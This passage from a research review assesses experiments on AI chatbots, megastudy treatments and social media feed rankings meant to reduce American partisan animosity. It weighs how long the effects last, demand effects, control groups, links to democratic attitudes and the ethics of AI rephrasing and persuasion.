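These checks cover only what the researchers measured. Walter's could not detect whether people who had since gone back to their old opinion were less likely to answer the follow-up survey. Disguising it as an unrelated survey also helps with this problem, because those people had little reason to avoid it.

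### Do changed beliefs outlast changed feelings?

Walter's chatbot had an immediate effect on opinions about aid to Ukraine (d = 0.42), and a significant effect remained after a month. The Republican chatbot in the longitudinal study had a similar immediate effect on feelings (d = 0.46), but most of it was gone in a week.

In the main text of his paper, Walter shows the size of the one-month effect only in a chart. He calls the effect durable, but an effect can shrink considerably and still be statistically significant. His follow-up also can't show whether changes in feelings toward opponents last, because the chatbot had not improved those feelings.

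A study of conspiracy theories provides stronger evidence that a conversation with AI can have a lasting effect on beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and it responded with evidence chosen for each person. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Belief fell even among people with entrenched views, and participants also believed less in conspiracy theories they had not discussed.

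The difference may arise because people can remember an argument and use it again, while the goodwill from a pleasant chat can be weakened by what they later hear about the other party. For example, a person who has learned that a conspiracy theory rests on a faked document can still remember this two months later, while a Democrat who liked a Republican chatbot may read about a Republican politician she can't stand the next day. No experiment has tested this explanation.

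The results from Kim and colleagues don't fit it well. They are especially useful here because the same people reported both feelings and beliefs, immediately and at least four weeks later. The agreeing opponent initially led people to place the other party 11.3 points closer to their own position. This change was larger than any change in warmth, but it did not last. The change in belief that did last was about people's own party, and it had initially been only half as large.

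Beliefs about what the parties think may be less stable than beliefs about whether a conspiracy happened. Dias and colleagues found that people's perceptions of the other party change a lot over time anyway. If synthetic contact works by correcting these perceptions, as Lira Luttges and colleagues believe, its effect on warmth might fade because the corrections fade. Lira Luttges and colleagues' one-week survey measured warmth but not beliefs about Republicans, so it can't test this explanation.

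The studies also differ in too many other ways to show that changes in belief generally last longer than changes in feeling. Their control groups differed, and the chatbot in Walter's control group supported people's original opinions, which could account for some of the difference he found at one month. Walter's participants had six minutes of arguments for a particular answer, and Costello and colleagues' participants received evidence on a question of fact. None of the chatbots meant to improve feelings made a comparable case for liking the other side.

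A fairer test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues about an issue or one that speaks for the other party, then survey both groups on the same later dates about their opinions and feelings.

### Would repeated conversations help?

A chatbot is always available, so people could talk with it every week. Lira Luttges and colleagues consider this a major advantage over meetings between people, but leave it to future research to test whether repeated conversations produce lasting warmth. Argyle and colleagues interpret their three-month result as a sign that the effects last only if treatment continues.

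The effects of other treatments tend to fade quickly. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. On average, the treatments reduced partisan animosity by 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect decayed within two weeks. According to a Dartmouth news article about the study, *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, three-quarters of the improvement disappeared in the first week. Synthetic contact lost at least as much of its effect in that week, whether measured by averages or by ranks.

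Holliday and colleagues then ran two experiments, the first with 3,500 people, to test whether several treatments in one sitting work better than a single treatment. In the second, with more than 5,000 people, they repeated treatments over time as "booster shots". Neither approach made the reduction in animosity substantially larger or longer-lasting. The researchers conclude that lasting change will probably depend on how political leaders behave and on the incentives that reward conflict, rather than on treating people one at a time.

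Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025) addressed the same question in *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*. The title indicates a more hopeful answer, so the evidence against repetition is not conclusive.

A simple calculation shows why weekly conversations with an out-party chatbot might not add up to much. Suppose every conversation raises warmth by 9.75 degrees, and 10.6% of the total gain is left a week later, as the averages in the longitudinal study suggest:

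- before the second conversation: 9.75 × 0.106 ≈ 1.03 degrees
- before the third: (1.03 + 9.75) × 0.106 ≈ 1.14 degrees
- before the fourth: (1.14 + 9.75) × 0.106 ≈ 1.15 degrees

After that, the gain hardly grows. Even if a quarter of it lasted from one week to the next, which is the upper end of the confidence interval, it would level off at about 3.3 degrees. People would feel warmer for a while after each conversation, but they would have to keep talking to the chatbot to stay that way.

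Real conversations could do better or worse than this. A second conversation might have less effect because the chatbot's views no longer surprise people. It might have more if people begin to notice reasonable opponents elsewhere, or if each conversation covers a new topic. Holliday and colleagues evaluated existing treatments, so their results may not apply to a chatbot that can continue where the last conversation ended.

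The two-session experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to testing how long the effects of AI interventions last. Participants kept the same role in both sessions, either defending their own view or playing devil's advocate. The researchers measured their general tendency to see things from other people's perspective at the start and end of each session.

People who defended their own view scored higher after the first conversation, but the second brought no further gain. People who played devil's advocate showed no significant change during either session, but their scores rose in the two weeks between them (d = 0.17, calculated from individual changes). Over the whole study, neither group's scores changed significantly.

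Zhu and colleagues compare the delayed rise to the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as people forget why they dismissed it. Participants may have forgotten the chatbot's eloquent defence of their own view sooner than the arguments they came up with against it.

This idea is interesting but has little evidence so far. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, and they had only ten essay writers for comparison. The devil's advocates also supported democratic norms slightly more at the end of the study than at the start, but the essay group was too small to show whether the chatbot caused the change.

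Everyone who came back had a second conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether two are better than one. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one conversation or several, and survey each group the same length of time after its last conversation. Otherwise, the people with more conversations might look warmer only because they had talked to the chatbot more recently.

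## How large are the effects beside those of other interventions?

Immediately after a conversation, the out-party chatbot in the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues made Democrats warmer toward Republicans by about as much as the best short videos and texts researchers have tested. Most other chatbots had smaller effects. Experiments that changed people's social media feeds shifted feelings toward opponents by only a degree or two, but those participants used their own accounts for days or months, while chatbot participants answered questions minutes after a chat.

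### The chatbot experiments side by side

The table shows effects immediately after the conversation. In the first seven rows, opponents are supporters of the other party. In the last four, they are people who disagree with the participant on one issue. A dash means the researchers measured something else or gave no overall figure in points.

| Treatment | Compared with | Warmth toward opponents | Gap between ratings of the two sides | Cohen's d |
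|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Broockman: video call about a perfect day | The same call without party labels | +9 | – | 0.34 |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues: out-party chatbot, both parties | The same people beforehand | +4.3 | – | 0.37 |
| Republican chatbot, three-group experiment | Chat about cats and dogs | +12.2 | – | 0.58 |
| Republican chatbot, longitudinal study | Chat about cats and dogs | +9.75 | – | 0.46 |
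| Kim and colleagues: agreeing opponent | Agreeing co-partisan | +4.3 | −5.3 | 0.18 |
| Disagreeing opponent | Agreeing co-partisan | +2.3 | −3.0 | 0.10 |
| Disagreeing co-partisan | Agreeing co-partisan | +0.9, not significant | −3.1 | 0.04 |
| Hruschka and Appel: listening chatbot | Chat about firefighters | – | – | 0.23 |
| The same listening chatbot | Unreceptive chatbot | – | – | 0.55 |
| Zhu and colleagues: defending one's own view | Playing devil's advocate | – | Shrank more | 0.21 |
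| Walter: moderating chatbot, Ukraine | Chatbot that took the participant's side | No significant difference | – | – |

The values of d are for warmth, except in the row for Zhu and colleagues, where they are for the gap. The values for Kim and colleagues are rough calculations from the spread of ratings before the conversation.

These effects are safer to compare in thermometer degrees than in d. Two of the treatments raised out-party warmth by 4.3 degrees, but d was 0.37 for the one tested in a before-and-after study and 0.18 for the other. A change of 4.3 degrees gives a d of 0.37 only if the standard deviation is about 12 degrees. Thermometer ratings have a standard deviation about twice that large, so the researchers must have divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. Calculated the same way as the others, d would be about 0.2.

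The table leaves out the rephrasing assistant because its main benefits were to conversation quality (4 points) and democratic reciprocity (2.5 points), which can't be compared with degrees of warmth. For the same reason, the table leaves out the gains in reciprocity after GPT-4's conversations about education.

### Twenty-five treatments in one experiment

Treatments from different studies are hard to compare because the studies differ in their participants, questions and control groups. A megastudy avoids this problem by testing many treatments in a single experiment. For one megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues invited academics and people who work to reduce political division to submit ideas, and received 252 from 17 countries. With the help of 29 experts, they chose 25 and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. The participants came from online survey panels and matched American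 partisans on key demographics.

The researchers measured partisan animosity on a scale from 0 to 100 that gave equal weight to a feeling thermometer and a sharing task. In the task, participants divided 50 cents between themselves and a stranger who supported the other party. The control group gave the stranger 17.6 cents on average.

Of the 25 treatments, 23 significantly reduced animosity compared with an untreated control group. The average reduction was 5.0 points, close to the 5.4 points that Holliday and colleagues found across earlier studies. The table shows the four best treatments and three others.

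| Rank | What participants did | Change in animosity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watched pairs of British people bond despite political disagreements | −10.5 |
| 2 | Read that the media profit from division and that most Americans are tired of it | −10.2 |
| 3 | Read that Democrats and Republicans share an American identity that includes support for democracy | −9.2 |
| 4 | Watched people talk about what others may miss about them | −9.0 |
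| 15 | Answered eight policy questions and saw how far the parties' views overlap | −3.4 |
| 16 | Guessed the parties' positions in a chat and received corrections from a chatbot | −3.3 |
| 25 | Read that their own party would dominate politics for the foreseeable future | +0.6, not significant |

An earlier draft, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022), reports a d of 0.53 for the best treatment. The Republican chatbot's effect is about as large, with a d of 0.46 to 0.58. The agreeing opponent's gain of 4.3 degrees is slightly below the megastudy's average.

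These results don't establish that an out-party chatbot works as well as the best video, because none of the experiments compared here gave some people the chatbot and others the video. The two large chatbot effects come from samples of Democrats only, while the megastudy included both parties. When Lira Luttges and colleagues included Republicans, in the before-and-after study, the gain was only 4.3 degrees. The chatbot experiments also used only the thermometer, not the decision about money. Their controls were stricter, though, because the comparison groups were given something to do.

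In a forecasting contest that the draft also describes, academics who study polarization put the average chance that a treatment would reduce animosity at 47%, and people working in the field put it at 56%. In fact, 92% of the treatments did. Even an audio meditation on being kind to others produced a significant reduction. A chatbot that lowers animosity in a survey immediately after a conversation has therefore done what most carefully chosen treatments do.

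The megastudy's effects also faded, but apparently less quickly than the Republican chatbot's. Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 people again about two weeks later to test ten of the treatments, including the seven strongest. Six of the ten still significantly reduced animosity, and on average about 32% of the original effect remained. In the longitudinal chatbot study, about 11% remained after one week. The measures differ, so this doesn't prove that a video's effect lasts longer than a conversation's, but there is no sign that talking with a chatbot makes the effect last longer.

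### The megastudy's own chatbot

The chatbot in the megastudy asked participants to guess where Democrats and Republicans stand on various political issues, then told them how far apart the parties' supporters really are. This is closer to a quiz than to a conversation with an opponent. The experiment had ended by August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Voelkel and colleagues do not describe the chatbot as a language model or as speaking for either party.

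The treatment reduced animosity by 3.26 points, a d of about 0.16. It ranks 16th of 25 in the study's chart, though many differences between neighbouring treatments are too small to be meaningful. It did significantly better than only about three of the others.

The treatment ranked just above the chatbot treatment showed participants the overlap between the parties after each of eight policy questions. It conveyed a similar message and had almost the same effect (3.43 points), so the chat format seems to have added little, although the two treatments also differed in their questions and feedback.

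Walter argues that AI might improve on the megastudy because none of its treatments could be adapted to the individual. The winning video was the same for everyone, but the chatbot did respond to each person's guesses, and it came well behind four treatments that did not adapt. Although a language model can adapt much more than a quiz can, the megastudy gives no reason to expect that adapting a message will matter more than choosing a good one.

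The ranking is also evidence about why out-party chatbots make people warmer. Lira Luttges and colleagues think the chatbots work mainly by correcting beliefs about the other party. In the megastudy, the two treatments that corrected beliefs about policy reduced animosity by little more than 3 points, while those that showed likeable people with different politics reduced it by 9 or 10. If the Republican chatbot only taught Democrats what Republicans think about the environment, its effect would probably be closer to 3 points than to 10, but it was more like the effect of the treatments that showed likeable people.

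However, participants who learned that few of their opponents support undemocratic actions became less hostile than those who learned about opponents' policy views. The treatment about undemocratic actions ranked seventh. People may care less about whether opponents share their policy views than about whether opponents threaten them. An out-party chatbot could also correct beliefs about that threat, just by being reasonable.

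### Changing what people see on social media

Researchers can change the posts people already see instead of asking them to have a special conversation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X (formerly Twitter) with a browser extension that could reorder their feeds.

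A language model checked each political post for eight features drawn from the megastudy's outcomes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as polarizing if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

The study lasted ten days. For the first three, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved polarizing posts far down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. On the day after the experiment ended, participants rated people from the other party on a feeling thermometer:

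- Those who saw fewer polarizing posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06).
- Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79).

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because seeing more and seeing fewer of the same kind of post had opposite effects of similar size. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

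*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of choosing posts over six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension changed the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The analysis includes 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking. Some of the new rankings favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, one added news from a range of reliable sources, and another showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

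Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines thermometer ratings with a question about being friends with supporters of the other party. Two rankings had significant effects of their own, and both were slightly larger:

- favouring constructive posts and moving toxic ones down (0.042 standard deviations)
- adding news (0.044)

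The other three estimates pointed in the same direction but could be due to chance.

The gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Part of that change came from people cooling toward their own side, so the effect on partisan animosity was smaller than 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call the 1.5 degrees similar to the 2.1 degrees found by Piccardi and colleagues, but all of the 2.1 degrees was extra warmth toward the other side.

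These results are small, but several earlier field experiments found no effect. Stray and colleagues cite large studies on Facebook and Instagram in which restoring a chronological feed, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources did not affect polarization.

### Why a large effect after a chat can matter less

The 9.75-degree gain after talking with a chatbot and the 1.5-point change after months of altered feeds measure different things. The chatbot figure is a peak, measured while the conversation is still fresh in people's minds. The feed figure is the difference between people living with a new feed and people who are not, whatever else they have read, heard or argued about that day.

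The chatbot's advantage disappears when the delays are more similar. One week after the conversation, the Republican chatbot's effect had fallen to 1.03 degrees and was no longer significant. That is less than the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found a day after a week of altered feeds. Timing also mattered in their study. The effect of seeing fewer polarizing posts was 3.24 degrees when participants answered a thermometer question inside the feed, and about a third smaller in the next day's survey.

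The chatbot experiments also required more attention. Participants had to spend five or ten minutes on one conversation, and the researchers excluded people who kept switching to other browser tabs. In a feed, people scroll past most posts, and the changes affected only some of them. Most people also use social media on their phones, where neither extension worked.

A small effect can still add up to more if it lasts. Suppose that the whole 9.75 degrees lasted for a week and then vanished, which is much more generous than the data. Averaged over a year, one conversation would then make a person warmer by:

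9.75 / 52 ≈ 0.19 degrees

A platform could keep a new ranking in place all year and apply it to every user, including people who would never use a chatbot to talk with an opponent. If the gap stayed 1.5 points smaller throughout, the average effect would be several times larger than that of a single chat, even if only half of that change came from warmer feelings toward the other party. Stray and colleagues expect an even larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people would share less hostile content and popular accounts would change what they post, but their experiment could not test this. A platform would also have to agree to the change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media under the new rankings.

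Converting effects into years of rising animosity hides these differences. Voelkel and colleagues calculate that American partisans' animosity grew by about 0.6 points a year between 1978 and 2016, so the effect of an average treatment in the megastudy equaled about eight years of growth. Lira Luttges and colleagues also equate their 4.3-degree effect with eight years, and Piccardi and colleagues equate 2.11 degrees with three. The arithmetic is fair, but the national ratings fell and stayed low, while the effect of a chat is mostly gone after a week.

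### Could participants be telling researchers what they want to hear?

A Democrat who has just had a polite conversation with a Republican chatbot, and is then asked to rate Republicans from 0 to 100, can probably guess what the researchers hope to find. She may add ten points to be helpful. Researchers call this a demand effect, and it is a general threat to these studies because nearly all of them ask people directly how they feel.

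The threat is greatest when only the treatment group does something related to the question. In the three-group experiment, people who had debated cats and dogs or played Space Invaders had no reason to think the researchers wanted them to like Republicans.

Kim and colleagues discuss the problem in more detail than the other teams. They gave every group the same task, and they cite research in which telling participants the purpose of an experiment hardly changed the results. In that research, paying participants to give the expected answers did not reliably change the results either.

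This is reassuring, but people who talked with a friendly opponent still had more reason than those who talked with an ally to suspect that the study was about liking opponents. The researchers accept that they can't rule out such effects.

Other experiments provide different checks:

- Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience on X. About 74% had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. People who don't know what has changed can hardly adjust their answers to it.
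- In the megastudy, being nice to opponents cost money. The treatments raised the average gift by 2.2 cents, or 4.4% of the 50 cents, which is similar to their effect on the thermometer. Treatments that did well on one measure also tended to do well on the other (r = 0.83).
- Lira Luttges and colleagues gave people a real choice between talking with an opponent and thinking about death. The out-party chatbot increased the share who chose to talk by six percentage points.
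- Zhu and colleagues told participants that the purpose was to collect opinions for training AI.

None of these checks covers the largest chatbot effects, of 10 to 12 degrees. The megastudy suggests that people's warmer feelings toward opponents aren't limited to their survey answers, but it did not include an out-party chatbot. The choice experiment included one, but the effect was modest, and a person can be willing to talk with an opponent without liking opponents any better.

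### Measuring at once, and measuring paid volunteers

Results measured immediately also overstate lasting change, because someone in a good mood after a pleasant chat may rate almost anyone more warmly. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their immediate estimates as upper limits on lasting change. Most follow-up surveys found little or no remaining effect. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer polarizing posts felt about 5 points less angry when asked in the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no clear difference.

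Another problem is that nearly all the chatbot studies recruited people from online platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, where they are paid for completing surveys. These participants finish a conversation that other people might abandon after one message. Voelkel and colleagues warn that treatments may work less well on people who are not paid to attend to them.

Lira Luttges and colleagues ran the three-group experiment on Prolific and the longitudinal study on CloudResearch Connect, and found a large immediate effect both times, so the effect does not depend on the users of one platform. Hruschka and Appel used quotas to make their second sample resemble the American population in age, gender, race and ethnicity, and the megastudy used similar ones. But quotas only correct for characteristics like age, not for willingness to do surveys.

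The feed experiments come closest to ordinary life because people used their own accounts, but survey companies recruited these participants too. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in the study by Stray and colleagues, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. A better test would offer a chatbot to users of a news site without paying them, choose at random who gets the offer, and survey everyone later, including those who ignored the offer.

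### How the control group changes the number

The same treatment can look strong or weak depending on what the comparison group did. The clearest example in the table is Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot, whose effect is more than twice as large when compared with a blunt chatbot as when compared with small talk about firefighters.

The size of an effect can also depend on whether the control group does nothing or does something unrelated. The megastudy had a second control group, which the 2022 draft calls an active control. In the published chart, its effect falls between those of two treatments that reduced animosity by 1.8 and 2.1 points. Compared with this group, the megastudy's chatbot would have reduced animosity by less than 1.5 points instead of 3.3.

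Lira Luttges and colleagues had two control groups, one that chatted about pets and one that shot at aliens, and they gave almost identical ratings. The result therefore doesn't depend on which of these two activities people did, but it may still depend on neither group having thought about Republicans. A third control group that read a fair description of Republican views on the environment would have shown how much of the 12 degrees requires a chatbot.

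Kim and colleagues solved that problem by having their comparison group talk about politics too. But that group talked with a co-partisan who agreed with them, which may itself have changed how they felt about the other party, so the 4.3-degree estimate could be too low or too high.

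## Would lower animosity be good for democracy?

Lower animosity would probably make Americans more trusting of one another and less opposed to cooperation between the parties, but it is much less clear that it would make them more committed to democratic rules. In several experiments, people came to feel better about their opponents but stayed just as willing to accept undemocratic practices by their own side. Tools that soften messages or moderate opinions also carry risks, though most of the possible harms have not been measured.

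### The case for less hostility

An election settles a dispute only if the losers accept the result and the winners let them compete again. Both are easier for people who think their opponents have a right to be heard. Argyle and colleagues base their case for the rephrasing assistant on this idea. They suggest that people who accept their opponents as legitimate may be more likely to support democratic institutions as a way to resolve conflicts and compromise, even if they never agree. They also cite research that links hostile rhetoric to partisan violence and withdrawal from politics.

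Dislike of the other party may also lead voters to excuse violations of democratic principles by their own. In their megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues point out that American partisans generally say they support these principles, yet a majority would vote for a candidate from their own party who had violated them. In 2022, nearly 300 candidates who had denied or questioned the result of the 2020 election won Republican nominations, and more than 170 won office. A voter who can't bear to see the other party in power may consider such a candidate the lesser evil.

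This reasoning is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is correlational. A better test is to reduce animosity among randomly chosen people and see whether their other attitudes change.

### Warmer feelings, unchanged principles

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability*, ran five such experiments with 12,341 people in total. They used several methods to shift affective polarization by an amount they equate with undoing three decades of change. They then measured political outcomes, such as how people reacted to information about their representatives in Congress. Answers to general questions about interpersonal attitudes changed, but the researchers found no evidence of an effect on many political outcomes. Santoro and Broockman's video calls had also not improved democratic accountability.

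In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022) tested three interventions on 8,385 people and reached the conclusion in their title. In this research, anti-democratic attitudes are support for political violence or for actions that undermine fair elections, civil liberties, or checks and balances.

After participants talked with a chatbot, Kim and colleagues had them rate, on scales from 0 to 100, their support for violence by their own party's members against the other side and for undemocratic practices by their own party. Neither the agreeing opponent nor the disagreeing co-partisan meaningfully changed these ratings compared with the agreeing co-partisan.

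This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people already rejected violence and undemocratic practices. Answers rarely exceeded 20, which left little room for them to fall (a floor effect). The experiment therefore can't show whether a chatbot would change the minds of the few people who do support violence. The agreeing opponent also raised warmth by only about 4 degrees, which may be too little to affect anything else.

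The megastudy allows a more detailed answer because Voelkel and colleagues measured eight outcomes for each of their 25 treatments. If animosity drives anti-democratic attitudes, the treatments that reduce animosity most should also reduce those attitudes most. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the treatments' effects on each outcome and their effects on animosity.

| Outcome | Average in the control group (0 to 100) | Correlation with effects on animosity |
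|---|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 53.5 | 0.73 |
| Avoidance of the other party's supporters | 30.7 | 0.71 |
| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | 20.9 | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 52.5 | 0.56 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 51.6 | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | −0.02 |

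In the forecasting contest, both academics and people working in the field had expected correlations of about 0.5 for undemocratic practices and for violence.

Animosity is related to support for undemocratic candidates but hardly to support for undemocratic practices. Participants were asked whether their party should refuse to accept election defeats, and how they would vote if their party's candidate said it should. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that dislike of opponents has little to do with whether people find such an action acceptable. But voting against their own candidate could help the other party win, so it matters how much they dislike that party.

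Each correlation is based on only 25 treatments, so the difference between them is uncertain. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6 for undemocratic practices and from 0.2 to 0.8 for undemocratic candidates.

The four treatments that reduced animosity most, by 9 to 10.5 points, also significantly reduced support for undemocratic candidates. Earlier experiments may have found no such effect because their treatments were weaker. The Republican chatbot in Lira Luttges and colleagues' study initially raised warmth by about as much as these four treatments reduced animosity. It might therefore affect votes too, but that would need to be tested separately, and most of the increase in warmth was gone in a week.

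Three treatments reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices. One was the text about how the media profit from division, which was the second most effective at reducing animosity. The reason for the increases is unclear, since different treatments increased support among different political groups.

Support for undemocratic practices fell most, by 5.8 points, when participants learned how few of their opponents support undemocratic actions. People may be less willing to break the rules if they don't expect the other side to break them. The megastudy's chatbot, which corrected beliefs about policy, was not among the six treatments that reduced this support. Kim and colleagues note that an opponent can also surprise people by expressing a commitment to democracy. An out-party chatbot that explained why it would accept losing an election might therefore improve democratic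 attitudes more than one that talks about the environment.

### Is the United States an exception?

Most of the chatbot experiments were run in the United States, and the link between animosity and democratic attitudes may differ elsewhere. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* describes an experiment in several countries. Where polarization decreased, people became less willing to discriminate against political opponents, more supportive of democratic principles and more willing to compromise. Berntzen, one of the researchers, sees this as a clear causal relationship. But in the United States, the same treatment had no effect.

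A null result like this could mean either that the treatment failed to reduce polarization among Americans or that it succeeded but their democratic attitudes didn't change. The first explanation can't account for every American result, because Broockman and colleagues did change affective polarization and still found no wider political effects. But American experiments don't show that reducing animosity is pointless everywhere.

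*Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America*, a review of research, finds little evidence of a direct link between the two and recommends considering a wider range of causes among political elites and citizens. It still considers efforts to reduce polarization worthwhile, because polarization has probably made it harder for democracy to function. But it argues that these efforts should address core causes instead of behavioural symptoms, and a five-minute conversation whose effect mostly disappears within a week would fall into the second group.

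Reducing animosity could be worthwhile even if it did nothing to protect elections or democratic rules. Voelkel and colleagues cite studies that link animosity to poor mental health, damaged family relationships and discrimination at work. In their own results, treatments that reduced animosity also tended to make people more trusting and more comfortable with having friends in the other party.

### Does politeness blunt justified anger?

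Another objection is that hostility is sometimes deserved. Anger can be a reasonable response to a serious wrong, and it shows others how serious the wrong is. Demanding civility is therefore hardest on the people with the most to be angry about.

Suppose a woman whose son died in a school shooting talks with a man who opposes any new gun law. He can easily stay calm because he has lost nothing. If she has to acknowledge his concerns before he will listen, she has to make most of the emotional effort, and the reworded message may leave out what she most wanted him to understand. In one example rewrite, the rephrasing assistant turned an accusation about letting children suffer into a statement of policy preference.

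Argyle and colleagues call concerns about overemphasizing civility well-founded. They reply that they wanted people to feel understood and respected, which doesn't require either person to agree or to condone objectionable ideas. Participants could also reject any suggestion, so the grieving mother could have ignored the assistant. She might also have welcomed it if she wanted to be heard by someone who would otherwise stop reading.

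In the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, respectful messages received better replies than rude ones but changed people's views no more. Politeness might therefore get her a better conversation, but anger would not make her less persuasive. Only she can decide whether a better conversation is worth softening her message.

The reply by Argyle and colleagues is a good answer to the charge that the assistant silences people, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. The most popular of the three kinds of rewrite only made a message more polite, which is civility in the ordinary sense. People who received the reworded messages felt better understood, but those who sent them did not. Because the experiment assigned the assistant at random, neither side of the gun debate carried more of the burden. Outside the experiment, people with a grievance could end up softening their messages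 while only their opponents feel better understood.

The assistant also can't identify who deserves a respectful answer. Argyle and colleagues quote a definition of reciprocity under which citizens should respect opponents "who make a good-faith effort" to justify their views, but the assistant offered the same kinds of rewrite whether the other person was arguing sincerely or just trying to provoke.

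These harms are possible, but the published results do not show that anyone felt silenced or that a grievance lost its force. The researchers also did not compare people who had suffered from gun violence with those who hadn't.

### Whose words are they?

The person writing a message can reject the assistant's suggestion, but the recipient has no such choice because nothing in the conversation shows which messages came from a model. Argyle and colleagues compare the assistant to a trained human moderator, but both people can usually see when a moderator steps in, and only one of them could see the assistant.

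Whether AI rephrasing deceives the recipient depends on what the message leads them to believe. A sentence like "I can see you care a lot about this issue" suggests that the sender is willing to acknowledge the other person. A sender who chooses to send it has shown some willingness, much like someone who picks a greeting card with a printed verse.

The same sentence also suggests that the author paid attention, which could easily be false, because a model can accurately restate an argument that the author barely read. Participants almost never edited the suggestions they accepted, so recipients may have thought their partners listened more carefully than they did.

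A false impression of one partner could also affect how people see opponents in general. Recipients became more willing to respect everyone who disagreed with them about guns. If this was because they thought their partner had written the considerate words without help, their new respect rests partly on a mistake. But the mistake may be smaller than it seems, because people who used the assistant also reported more respect for their opponents, though the evidence for this is less certain.

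The gun experiment did not test how recipients would react to learning of the AI's role, and experiments in which people talked directly with an AI provide only indirect evidence. Hruschka and Appel's participants knew they were talking to a machine, yet the listening chatbot improved their feelings toward opponents more than small talk did, so acknowledgement can help even when people know it comes from an AI. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about partisan bias made a chatbot 28% less persuasive, so what people are told about an AI can also weaken its effect.

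Disclosure could matter more with a rephrasing assistant, because a reworded message seems to express the attitude of a real opponent.

A direct test would randomize whether one partner has the assistant and whether the other is told that AI may have helped. Among pairs with the assistant, comparing those who were told with those who weren't would show how much of its benefit remains after disclosure. Among pairs without it, the same comparison would show whether people stop believing considerate messages that opponents wrote themselves once they know that any such message might come from a model.

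### Who decides which way people move?

A chatbot that can moderate opinions could also push them in other directions, which Walter calls a dual-use problem. He suggests that public institutions such as the Library of Congress or Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education could run moderating chatbots. Braver Angels, an American citizens' movement, already offers its members an AI tool for practising difficult political conversations.

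A malicious operator could do harm with largely existing methods. GPT-4 has already persuaded people in both directions, and Hruschka and Appel's unreceptive chatbot left people colder toward opponents than small talk did, at least on the feeling thermometer.

Such shifts are less certain to change what people do. At the end of Walter's Ukraine experiment, participants could copy a prepared message asking their representative in Congress for more aid, less aid or a moderate amount, and follow a link to contact the representative. Few did, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The numbers were far too small to detect a modest effect, so this isn't strong reassurance. Walter also could not see whether anyone sent a message.

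There are also reasons not to be alarmed. Campaigns have always tried to persuade voters, and in Walter's immigration experiment a page of text changed people's views at least as much as the chatbot did. For a propagandist, a chatbot's low cost and the fact that people enjoyed talking to it more than reading might matter more than its arguments. Walter sees the European Union's AI Act, which has provisions on manipulative techniques, and its Digital Services Act as a starting point for regulation, but he warns that hostile governments will not feel bound by them.

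Even a well-meaning operator has to choose a target. In Walter's experiments, the target was the midpoint of a scale, and that midpoint depends on how researchers word the question. An out-party chatbot has no target opinion, but its designer decides how reasonable the other party will seem, and models may exaggerate the party's positions. Kim and colleagues describe AI as a "configurable political corrective" and suggest that it could challenge users' partisan expectations instead of agreeing with them. Whoever configures it must decide which expectations need correcting.

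The rephrasing assistant leaves more of this choice to its users, who see each suggestion and can reject it before it has any effect. Argyle and colleagues offer it as a model of how to use AI without promoting a political or social agenda. That is fair on gun policy, but the researchers did choose respect for opponents as a goal. People who talk with a moderating chatbot can disagree with its arguments, but they normally can't see the instructions behind them. A public institution could publish those instructions and let people decide whether to use the tool, though this wouldn't stop other operators from keeping their aims secret.
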